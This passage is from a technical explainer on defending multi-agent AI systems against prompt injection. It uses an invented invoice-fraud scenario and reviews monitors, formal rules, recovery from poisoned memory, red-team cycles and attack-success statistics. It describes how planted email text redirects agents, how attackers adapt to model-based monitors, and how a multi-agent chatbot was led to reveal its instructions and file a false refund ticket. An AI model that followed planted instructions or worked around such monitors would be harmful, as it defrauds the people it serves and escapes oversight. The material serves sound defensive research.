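The payment check works because the company could state its rule in advance and a program could compare the numbers. Some harmful runs break no written rule. For instance, Planner might ask Ledger to look up one supplier after another. Each lookup would be an ordinary request, but together they would give the contractor that runs Ledger the whole supplier list. A monitor evaluates a run as it unfolds, so it can respond to the combination of steps.

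### How monitors differ from fixed rules

A monitor carries information from one step to the next. Dongol defines one by a starting state, a function that allows or refuses each request, and a function that updates the state after each step. For example, the update might withdraw a tool once the agent has read untrusted content. Fixed rules can use history too, as FORGE's rules about influence do. Many monitors instead use a model to judge whether the run looks like an attack. These monitors can catch attacks that no rule covers, but they can also misjudge a run, and the attacker's text may influence the verdict.

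Earlier actions matter because the last step of an attack often looks ordinary. *ORBIT* (2026) describes a monitor for multi-agent systems that ignores them. A small model, GPT-5 Nano, receives only the current message or tool call and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The monitor blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more. If Payer asks to send money to an account, this monitor can't determine whether the account number came from the supplier's record or from an email.

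Developers can build a monitor from recordings of ordinary work or of attacks. *Agent-Sentry* takes the first approach. It turns each recorded run into a graph showing which earlier step supplied each argument, then blocks actions that don't fit the legitimate runs. A fast classifier decides the clear cases and passes on the rest for a closer check. This approach doesn't depend on having seen an attack before, but it may block legitimate actions that are new, such as a first payment to a carpenter.

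### TrajGuard

Zhu and Yang took the second approach with TrajGuard. They started with the attacks TrajRed had generated, kept the training runs in which the agent got far along the harmful sequence, and condensed those runs into short patterns. Each pattern describes the context of the attack and what the agent did.

TrajGuard gives these patterns to two model-based scorers, which it calls gates. Both run on Qwen3.5-9B without extra training.

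| Gate | When it runs | What it receives besides the patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Content gate | After a tool returns outside content, before the agent reads it | The user's request and the content |
| Action gate | After the agent proposes tool calls, before they run | The user's request, the recent history and the proposed calls |

Each gate returns a risk score from 0 to 1. The run continues if the score is below 0.35. From 0.35 up to 0.75, it continues but TrajGuard records a caution. TrajGuard ends the whole run if either gate returns 0.75 or above at any step.

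In the earlier Slack example, both gates scored the attack 1.0. The stated reasons included a conflict with the user's request and a match with recorded attacks that collected data and posted it elsewhere.

The main test used the same single agent as before, running on Qwen3-4B. The first three columns give attack success rates.

| Defence | Fixed templates (average) | AdvAgent | TrajRed | Benign utility |
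|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 34.9% | 41.8% | 54.0% |
| Repeating the user's request | 9.9% | 27.1% | 31.9% | 42.8% |
| Prompt injection detector | 1.3% | 9.0% | 6.4% | 27.8% |
| TrajGuard | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.7% |

The detector stopped most attacks but also kept the agent from completing nearly half of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise complete. TrajGuard stopped more attacks and let the agent complete more ordinary tasks. Its content gate alone cut TrajRed's success to zero, while its action gate alone left it at 1.4 percent. Moving the blocking threshold between 0.55 and 0.95 changed neither attack success nor utility, which suggests that few of the scores that affected these results fell in that range.

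Zhu and Yang trained TrajRed on the undefended agent and then switched on TrajGuard, so no attacker in these tests had trained against the monitor. They leave attackers who know about the gates to future work. This is a serious omission because adaptive attacks have done well against other published defences. TrajGuard's gates are also models that read the attacker's text, so an attacker could write text aimed at both the gates and the agent.

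The recorded attacks also resembled the test attacks. TrajRed built both from the same six templates, and Zhu and Yang split the cases between training and testing by pair of user request and attacker's goal, so the same goal could appear in both. The office-work group, for example, has 14 goals and 406 pairs, of which 324 went into training. AdvAgent does not use the templates and still never succeeded, which is some evidence that the gates respond to more than familiar wording. But Zhu and Yang did not test the gates without the recorded patterns, so it is unclear how much the recordings contribute. A success rate of zero over a limited set of tests also does not rule out occasional successes.

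The same undefended model completed 54.0 percent of ordinary tasks in this test but only 30.8 percent in the comparison of model sizes. The paper does not explain the gap, though the two tests may have used different tasks or averaged them differently. Comparing 54.0 percent with the 52.7 percent completed under TrajGuard is still useful because both figures come from one test. If that test used the same 71 user requests as the attack tests, the loss is about one request. However, the agent failed nearly half of its tasks even without a monitor, so the result is little evidence of how much TrajGuard would reduce task completion for a more capable agent on longer work, where the gates would have more chances to raise a false alarm.

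TrajGuard would probably help protect the invoice assistant against an email that tells the agents to send the supplier list to a stranger. It would be a poor replacement for the payment check, because TrajRed's attacks contain instructions that conflict with the user's request, and a false invoice may contain no such instructions.

### Rebuilding a run from messages and system events

TrajGuard's tests involved one agent, so all the steps were in one sequence. In a multi-agent system, the steps of an attack may be spread over several agents' logs. Some may appear only in the operating system's kernel records, which show what a script did but not why.

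Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems*, present a monitor called AScope that combines both kinds of record. It works in four steps:

1. AScope collects the agents' messages and tool requests, along with the kernel's record of processes, files and network connections. It matches them by time and joins them into one graph.
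2. A model finds sensitive items in the text, such as passwords and contact details, and AScope attaches them to the matching events.
3. AScope scores each event, with higher scores for sensitive data, risky operations and untrusted destinations. It then scores each path through the graph.
4. A supervising model examines the highest-scoring paths. It checks whether they fit the user's request, whether they send sensitive data to an untrusted destination, and whether control passes to something with more privileges without authorisation.

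The score of a path is

score = Σ γ^(T − tᵢ) × wᵢ

where wᵢ is the score of event i, tᵢ is when it happened, T is the time of the last event, and γ is a constant no greater than 1. When γ is below 1, older events count for less. Suppose γ is 0.99 and time is in hours. An email that Reader opened a day before the payment keeps 79 percent of its weight, but one from 30 days earlier keeps less than 0.1 percent. A false account number can wait that long in the notes file, so the company would have to choose γ with such delays in mind.

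Cai and colleagues tested AScope on ten attack scenarios in multi-agent systems. In one, an untrusted agent persuades a planning agent to have a data agent read staff records, and an email agent then sends them outside. People had marked 72 agents, files and other items as part of the attacks, joined in 23 paths. AScope found 55 of the items and wrongly included two others. It recovered 13 complete paths and reported three false ones. It found at least one correct path in every scenario, which would give an investigator a starting point, but it missed ten paths, so a defender could not rely on it to list every route. Given raw logs instead of the graph, the model found only about a fifth of the items.

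These scenarios all contained attacks, so they give no false-alarm rate for ordinary work. A second test used 645 recorded AgentDojo runs, all from single agents that had encountered planted instructions. AScope and AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor from the open-source LlamaFirewall project, each flagged 284 of the 288 runs in which the attack had succeeded. AScope also flagged 81 of the 357 runs in which the attack had failed (22.7 percent), compared with 35 (9.8 percent) for AlignmentCheck. AgentDojo does not record system events, so AScope had only half of its usual evidence.

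A false alarm here means that an agent resisted an attack. That can be worth reporting to a security team, but automatic blocking would interrupt a run that was going well.

AScope took between 52 and 197 seconds to analyse a scenario of about 2,000 log entries, depending on the model. That delay is acceptable for a payment but usually too long for an agent answering a customer. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) proposes using fixed rules to select which pending actions a model should review, so that only those actions wait for its verdict.

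AScope seems better suited to leaks than to invoice fraud, because the company's bank would be on the list of trusted destinations and paying an invoice fits the user's request. To catch the fraud, the supervising model would have to detect that the account number came only from an email.

### Formal rules over recorded runs

A monitor can also track history without using a model as judge. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) used the same temporal logic and the same program, MonPoly, as Maris. They replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, so no agent had to run again.

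Their five general rules cover destroying data, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or devices. Each rule requires an earlier approval. The monitor reports a violation of the payment rule when

payment(a) ∧ ¬ ONCE approved(a)

In words, action *a* is a payment that no one approved earlier in the run. On AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, the five rules flagged 70.1 percent of 1,931 successful attacks. They also flagged 36 of 123 ordinary runs (29.3 percent). On STAC, a set of 483 attacks made up of tool calls that each look harmless alone, they flagged 71.8 percent.

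In 52.4 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, in time to block it. In another 17.7 percent, the first alarm came at that call, so the monitor could prevent the harm only by holding the call until the check finished. In the remaining 29.9 percent, no rule fired.

The approval condition had no effect on AgentDojo. Each run has only one user message, at the start, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything, and the rules flagged every risky kind of action. In the banking tasks, they caught 97.4 percent of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2 percent of ordinary runs. Approvals do appear in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent must ask before making changes. In 52.5 percent of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user gives permission before a change. However, τ-bench has no attacks, so Kekatos and colleagues could not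 measure detection on it.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a live test of an agent that responds to computer incidents and must have approval before a destructive repair. The monitor blocked the repair when the approval was missing or too old. The approval data came from ordinary software, not from the model. The test had only four runs and used a small Llama model.

Rules that use more of the run's history raise fewer false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general payment rule with one that fires only if the payee never appeared in the earlier account records. On the banking tasks, false alarms fell from 11 to 6 out of 25 ordinary runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. Yu and colleagues tested a similar rule with a live agent (see the previous section).

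This rule is only as reliable as the history it uses, and part of that history is text from the attacker. In the first version, text that resembled an account record could make the rule treat the attacker as a known payee. With such text added, the rule no longer flagged 94 percent of the 403 banking runs it had flagged before. Kekatos and colleagues then accepted a payee only if it appeared in the answer to a lookup that the agent had made. The same attack then failed in every run, and detection and false alarms did not change. Tests without such an attack would have given both versions identical scores. The stronger version still depends on the lookup tool returning accurate results.

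The monitors' results measure different things, so they do not rank the systems.

| Monitor | Test | Attacks caught | Cost or false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajGuard | Live single agent on AgentDojo | TrajRed's success fell from 41.8% to 0.0% | Benign utility fell from 54.0% to 52.7% |
| AScope | Ten multi-agent attack scenarios | 13 of 23 paths | 3 false paths; no ordinary runs |
| AScope | 645 recorded AgentDojo runs | 284 of 288 | 81 of 357 runs in which the attack failed |
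| Five general rules | Recorded GPT-4o runs on AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 | 36 of 123 ordinary runs |
| Payee rule | Recorded GPT-4o banking runs | 403 of 576 | 6 of 25 ordinary runs |

### What happens after an alarm

The simplest response is to block the suspicious step. The ORBIT monitor prevents blocked tool calls from running, notifies the agent of the refusal, and removes blocked messages from the conversation. TrajGuard instead ends the run, so a fraudster could stop the invoice assistant's payments to every supplier that week with one obviously malicious email. Zhu and Yang's utility figures do not include this disruption, because they measured utility only on runs without attacks. Holding back only the suspicious email or payment would let the other work continue.

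Quarantine cuts an agent off from the others. It is useful when the company does not know what else the agent might do, but it also stops the agent's legitimate work, as Zhan and colleagues found when they quarantined a planner.

The company can also revoke permissions. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) calls rapid revocation the main way to contain a suspected compromise, and recommends permissions that expire automatically in case revocation comes late. AgentCap's payment tokens, for example, expire after 30 seconds.

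Retries complicate revocation. Suppose Payer requests a payment, the bank makes it, but the confirmation gets lost. The company then withdraws Payer's permission, and the software tries again. The retry must not use the withdrawn permission or send the money again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found less research on this problem than on any other part of managing shared memory.

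### Why stopping the spread is not recovery

Suppose the fraudster's email arrives on Monday, apparently from a real supplier called Birch, with a false account number. Reader saves the number in the notes file and puts it in a summary for Planner. On Wednesday, Payer tries to pay the account and a monitor blocks the payment. The company deletes the email and quarantines Reader. This stops the attack from spreading further from Reader, but several copies of the false number remain.

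| Place | What remains | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Notes file | The false number, listed under Birch | Remove or rebuild the entry |
| Planner's conversation | Reader's summary | Remove the summary and anything based on it |
| Payer's conversation | The number from the notes file | Start again from clean notes |
| Pending work | The task of paying Birch | Cancel it and create a new one |

The next time Payer tries to pay Birch, it will read the same entry. The payment check would refuse the payment again, because the number is not in Birch's record. But an employee might conclude from the repeated refusals that the record is wrong and change it to match the notes file. The check would then accept the fraudster's account.

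Yang and colleagues write that "containment is not recovery". To recover, the defender must find everything derived from the attack, withdraw any authority that came with it, repair stored information, and verify that the protected property holds again.

Restoring Sunday's copy of the notes file would remove the false number, but also every honest invoice that Reader had saved since then. The false number would still be in the agents' conversations. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) argues that, for databases in general, reversing a change to stored data does not remove conclusions that a model has already drawn from that data. The paper proposes tracking which conclusions depend on which data, so that a repair can remove only the affected ones from an agent's working memory.

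Automatic retries can reintroduce an attack. Systems often save an agent's observations after an error so that developers can diagnose it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes how, on the next attempt, an agent may treat those observations, including any planted instructions, as a legitimate record of the previous attempt.

*PropGuard* (2026) describes a repair method for multi-agent systems. The method finds the agent where the malicious influence entered, cleans that agent's stored state, has a model write a new response to the original task, and replays the downstream agents. For the invoice assistant, this would mean running Reader again without the fraudulent email, replacing its summary and notes, and then repeating the work of Planner and Payer. The replay would have to skip any payments that had already gone through, or the company would pay those suppliers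 twice.

PropGuard's repair model receives the compromised agent's memory and tool outputs, so it may also read the attacker's text. A program could repair the notes file with less risk by deleting every entry whose provenance label points to the fraudulent email. Without those labels, the company might have to discard everything Reader had written since Monday and read the mail again.

To verify the repair, the company can search the notes, conversations and supplier records for the false account number. A planted instruction is harder to find because Planner may have reworded it, and a search for the original text would miss the new version. The company would need the provenance record to trace that version back to the email.

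## Running testing and defence as one cycle

Cleaning the notes file removes one false account number, but the next fraudulent email could add another. The company also has to attack the repaired system to find out whether the repair closed the route. A repair can fail, stop ordinary work or open a new route, so testing and defence have to continue as a cycle.

### Seven steps and their records

Each round has seven steps, and each step should produce a record for comparison in the next round. The results in the last column are invented.

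| Step | Record to keep | Invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Map the system | Agents, models, tools, permissions and links, with the date and every known route to a protected action | Three routes lead from the mail to the payment |
| Attack it | Every attempt, including failures, with its trajectory, the model versions and the definition of success | 30 of 50 emails cause a false payment through the notes file |
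| Explain the cause | The earliest step that went wrong, and a result that would disprove the explanation | Payer accepts a number that is not in the supplier's record |
| Change a control | The old and new versions, and the routes the change should close | The payment tool refuses numbers that came only from the mail |
| Rerun the old attacks | The result of each attack before and after the change | The same 50 emails cause no false payments |
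| Run unseen attacks | Who wrote them, what the writer knew about the control, and how many tries the writer had | A tester who knows about the check tries to get a supplier's record changed |
| Rerun ordinary tasks | Refusals, errors and delays before and after the change | 97 of 100 payments go through, and three wait for new supplier records |

When a run contains several mistakes, testers need a rule for choosing which one to record as the cause. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels each failure by its earliest identifiable cause. In the invoice fraud, that might be Reader saving the account number without marking that it came from an email. The best place for a control can be somewhere else, such as the payment tool, so the record should include both the cause and the best place for a control.

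Defenders should change one control at a time if they can, so they can tell which change produced a good result. Yang and colleagues recommend the same for experiments on how a system's configuration affects its security, and ask researchers to report any other changes that came with the one they were studying.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends turning every attack that testers discover into an automated test that each new version must pass before release. Passing shows that the known weaknesses are still closed, but it is weak evidence about other attacks, because the defenders studied the old ones when they wrote the repairs. Testers should therefore withhold some attacks from the people who design the controls and report the results for those attacks separately. If none of 100 old attacks succeeds but 8 of 20 new ones do, the combined rate is under 7 percent, which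 hides the 40 percent success rate for new attacks. Once defenders have used a new attack to improve a rule, it should be counted with the old ones.

The ordinary tasks need as much care as the attacks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a loop for repairing the programs that score AI agents' work. One agent tries to get full marks without doing the task, a second patches the scoring program, and a third attempts the task honestly. If the honest attempt fails, the loop undoes the patch and gives the failure record to the patching agent. A simpler version only checked that one reference solution still passed. The patching agent then blocked a legitimate programming function along with the exploits, and the check missed it because the reference solution never used that function. Similarly, a company that tests the invoice assistant only on established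 suppliers would not discover that a new rule blocks payments to new ones.

### A small cycle on one agent

Qi and colleagues ran a full round on a single agent using Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The agent had five simulated tools for searching documents, querying a database, reading files, writing files and sending messages. It broke a rule in 4 of 24 scenarios. In two of them, it followed instructions planted in a tool's output and wrote to a protected location. In the third, it sent confidential data outside the organisation, and in the fourth, it forwarded staff records after an emotional appeal.

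The team marked everything a tool returned as untrusted data and told the agent never to follow instructions inside it. The team also blocked risky actions, such as sending messages, to simulate requiring human approval. After these changes, violations on the same 24 scenarios fell from four to one. The agent refused no legitimate requests before or after.

The fall from four to one is weak evidence. The paper reports totals, so suppose that only three scenarios changed, all from a violation to a success. If the repairs made no difference, a changed scenario would be equally likely to get better or worse. The chance that all three would change in the same direction is

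p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

This exact paired test compares each scenario with itself before and after the repairs. For a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, at least six scenarios would have had to improve, even if none got worse. The team designed the repairs from these same scenarios, so the test doesn't show how well they handle new attacks. Because the team applied both repairs at once, the test also doesn't show which repair helped.

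The remaining violation came from a user who directly asked the agent to send confidential data. Qi and colleagues count a forbidden attempt as a violation even if the approval step blocks it, so their count measures what the agent tries to do but not whether the control stops it. A company should record attempts and completed actions separately because it needs to know both.

A revised version of the paper provides stronger evidence. It applies the same two repairs to 13 models from seven families, using 100 scenarios, 76 of them new. The main score is the share of scenarios failed, weighted by severity. It fell for all 13 models and reached zero for two. But Qwen3-32B's score fell only from 0.462 to 0.443, because most of its failures came from users directly asking for private data or biased decisions, and the repairs did little about such requests. The score also combines the original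 24 scenarios with the new ones, and each model ran each scenario only once with the repairs and once without.

### An attacker and a defender that take turns

*RvB* ("Red Team vs. Blue Team"; Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated most of the cycle. One agent attacks the target, another repairs it, and they repeat this for several rounds. The models do not learn between rounds, so any improvement comes from changes to the target. RvB hardened a web application and a chatbot's filter, neither of which was a multi-agent system.

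The web application was a pharmacy management program with ten known vulnerabilities. In each round, the attacker broke in and wrote a report, and the defender used it to find the fault and change the code. Huang and colleagues counted a repair as successful only if the attack failed and the application still worked. The success rate reached 90 percent by the fifth round.

For comparison, Huang and colleagues ran a group of cooperating agents without an attacker. The group's patches broke the application in up to 60 percent of cases. Attacks on the broken application also failed, so a test that checked only for failed attacks would have counted these patches as successful defences. RvB's patches never broke the application. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's reports, which identified the fault and so kept the defender from making indiscriminate changes. RvB also used 18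 percent fewer tokens than the cooperating agents. The sample was small, with ten vulnerabilities in one application.

The second target was a filter that screened requests to Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small chatbot model. The attacker rewrote harmful requests until one got through, and the defender added rules based on the successful attacks. The filter rarely refused the harmless requests used to test whether the new rules blocked too much. Over four rounds, the share of harmful requests that the filter stopped rose from zero to 45 percent. Successful attacks took an average of 1.5 tries at the start and 11.1 at the end. Later versions of the filter also did better against attacks saved from earlier rounds.

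The filter did far better against fixed attacks from other benchmarks than against an attacker that adapted to it. On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, the first version stopped 96 percent and the final version 99 percent. The adaptive attacker always got past the first version and still succeeded with 55 percent of its harmful requests in the last round. Those attacks targeted the filter before its last update, and nobody let the attacker adapt to the final version. A company should end its cycle with a test, so that its last repair has faced new attacks before release.

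### Attacks on a multi-agent application

Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* reports tests on a system much more like the invoice assistant, a sample application for Amazon Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for building agents. A supervisor agent passed work to three specialist agents, which forecast energy use, advised on solar panels and managed peak demand. The attacker was an ordinary user of the application's chat window, and the invoice example excludes such user-level attacks.

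The test had four stages:

1. Find out whether the supervisor handles every request or a router sends simple ones straight to a specialist.
2. Learn what each specialist does.
3. Get a request to a chosen specialist unaltered.
4. Make the specialist act on the request.

In the last stage, specialists paraphrased their instructions for the attacker and described their tools. The solar specialist also opened a false support ticket asking for a refund. The earlier stages did little harm by themselves, but each gave the attacker the information needed for the next. This is another reason to score partial progress.

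Unit 42 ran these attacks with Bedrock's protections switched off and the standard prompts unchanged. Bedrock's Guardrail against prompt attacks, which filters inputs and outputs, stopped all of them when turned on. Unit 42 and Amazon's security team also confirmed that Bedrock's default pre-processing prompt, which classifies requests before the agents handle them, blocks the attacks when developers configure it properly. Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself.

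A company that uses Bedrock should check that both settings are on. But the result covers only the rerun of old attacks. The post reports neither the number of attempts nor how many ordinary requests the settings would refuse, and it includes no attack designed to get past them. Palo Alto Networks, which runs Unit 42, sells protection for AI systems and advertises it in the post, so it has an interest in showing that such systems are vulnerable. Its finding that Amazon's own settings were enough goes against that interest.

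### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

The three cases measure different things, and so do most studies of attacks. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) cites a survey that found no consensus on how to judge success. It also cites a study in which the attack success rate changed with the number of tries, the model's settings and the wording of the prompt.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published attack success rates usually give the share of the attacker's goals that were reached, not the share of attempts that succeeded, and that the number of tries per goal varies. In one study they examine, a new method scored 89 percent and an older one 31 percent, but the new method had 392 tries at each goal and submitted the most promising response, while the older one had a single try. Over 392 independent tries,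 even an attack that works 1 percent of the time would have a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition without any special technique, sending each plain request to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times with the model's randomness set high. At least one response met the goal for 83 percent of the requests. The best specialised attack in an earlier study of the same model scored 88 percent, although the two studies judged success differently.

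Repeated tries on the same case are not independent, however. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. Attack success was 4.7 percent after one try, 33.6 percent after ten and 63.0 percent after a hundred. If every try had an independent 4.7 percent chance, the last two figures would be about 38 and 99 percent. Some cases evidently resist attack much better than others, so a company cannot reliably use the result for one email to calculate the risk from many. It has to test with as many tries as a fraudster could make.

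The model that judges whether attacks succeeded can also distort a comparison between systems. Suppose half the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. On the first system, it recognises 76 percent of successes and counts 16 percent of failures as successes, so the reported success rate is 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46. On the second, it recognises 90 percent of successes and counts 30 percent of failures as successes, so the reported rate is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

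A company can compare two versions of its system more fairly by using the same attacks, number of tries and definition of success for both.

### Attackers who know the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) reports that adaptive attacks broke 12 published defences, most of which had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

Narisetty and colleagues argue that checks on tool calls, which sit outside the model, have not yet faced comparable independent tests. They began with Progent, which cut attack success on AgentDojo from 25.8 to 4.2 percent for a single agent running on Qwen2.5-7B. A hand-written attack aimed at Progent succeeded 2.6 percent of the time, less often than the standard attacks, so it may not have been a demanding test. Narisetty and colleagues describe their result as one small data point from a weak model and a single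 attack template.

The record of an adaptive test should state what the attacker knew and how long the search lasted. In *AttriGuard* (2026), for example, the attacker receives a description of the defence and a summary of its visible behaviour, such as which tool calls it blocked, but has no access to the model's internal states. It has 200 tries at each test case.

An attacker who knows about the invoice assistant's payment check has little reason to keep sending false account numbers. It would be more useful to get the false number into the supplier's record, perhaps with a letter saying that the supplier has changed banks. Rerunning the old emails would not test this attack. If one of the agents can edit supplier records, the company needs to protect that action and add the routes to it to the map. If an employee makes the change by hand, the company needs a procedure for confirming it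 with the supplier.

### What zero successes can show

In the invented tests, 50 failed emails did not prove that the Ledger route was closed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate the risk that remains when no attack succeeds. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

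p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Independent attacks, none successful | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 141 | 2.1% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

Zhu and Yang had 141 test cases for TrajRed. Even if all were independent, zero successful attacks against TrajGuard would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2 percent. At that rate, a fraudster who sent 100 independent emails would have an 87 percent chance of at least one success.

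Testers often write many test cases from the same few templates, so the cases are not independent. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With ten tests per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, and 141 tests provide about as much information as 74 independent tests. The highest plausible rate then rises to roughly 4 percent. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

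Trials are counted differently in adaptive testing. A tester who sends 100 emails, adjusting each one based on the previous result, has run one trial, because the emails depend on one another. A second trial requires someone to start again without using what the first tester learned.

A failed campaign is also weak evidence of safety unless it would probably have succeeded against an unsafe system. Suppose a tester's campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptably safe ones. One failure then divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine, because 10 percent of unsafe systems resist the campaign, compared with 90 percent of safe ones. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85 percent of safe systems, a failure would reduce the odds by only a third. The company can check its testers by having them run the same campaign against the unrepaired assistant.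 If they fail there too, their failure against the repaired version is almost no evidence that the repair worked.

### When to test again and what it costs

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says that red teaming of AI agents must be continuous. Its guide covers tests of single models, whole workflows and dependencies between agents. The *Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* names model updates, new tools and changed prompts as reasons a system that passed testing at release may later fail. The same reasoning applies to new agents and new channels.

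| Change | What it can affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model for one agent | Which planted instructions it follows and how well it does its job | All attacks and ordinary tasks |
| New tool | The actions an attacker can reach, or the outside text that agents read | The map, attacks on the new routes, then all earlier tests |
| New agent | Links, shared notes and inherited permissions | The map, attacks through the new agent, then all earlier tests |
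| New channel, such as a supplier chat | The places where outsiders can enter text | The map, attacks from the new entry point, then all earlier tests |
| Changed prompt or rule | Routes that an earlier repair had closed | Old and unseen attacks, and ordinary tasks |

A newer or larger model can make a system less safe. Qi and colleagues tested more than one model from six families, and in four of those families the larger or newer model did worse before the repairs. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B had a risk score of 0.216, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.407. A company should therefore retest after an upgrade, even if the new model does better on general benchmarks.

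Retesting takes time and money. In RvB's work on the chatbot filter, the estimated cost of a round rose from $1.00 to $4.31 over four rounds as successful attacks took more tries. Controls also have running costs. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL needed nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended agent. It completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent without the defence. In ActGov's tests on AgentDyn, however, CaMeL completed no ordinary tasks, so a company should measure the loss on its own work.

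Kaur gives a rule for how many tests a company needs, based on how it weighs delay against harm. Suppose a company thinks attacks are equally likely to succeed 1 percent of the time, which is unsafe, or 0.5 percent, which is acceptable. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the company needs 915 independent attacks with no success before release. If both rates are ten times lower, it needs 9,204. At one minute per attack, run one after another, 915 attacks take about 15 hours and 9,204 take more than six days. During testing, the company could have a person approve every payment, which delays ordinary work but keeps the untested version from paying a fraudster.

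The payment check needs far fewer tests. It compares numbers and gives the same answer every time, so testers can try all 24 combinations of its four fields instead of estimating a rate. They also need to confirm that no payment can bypass the check. Most of the attack attempts can then go to the parts of the assistant that depend on a model's judgement, such as whether Reader copies a planted instruction into its summary.
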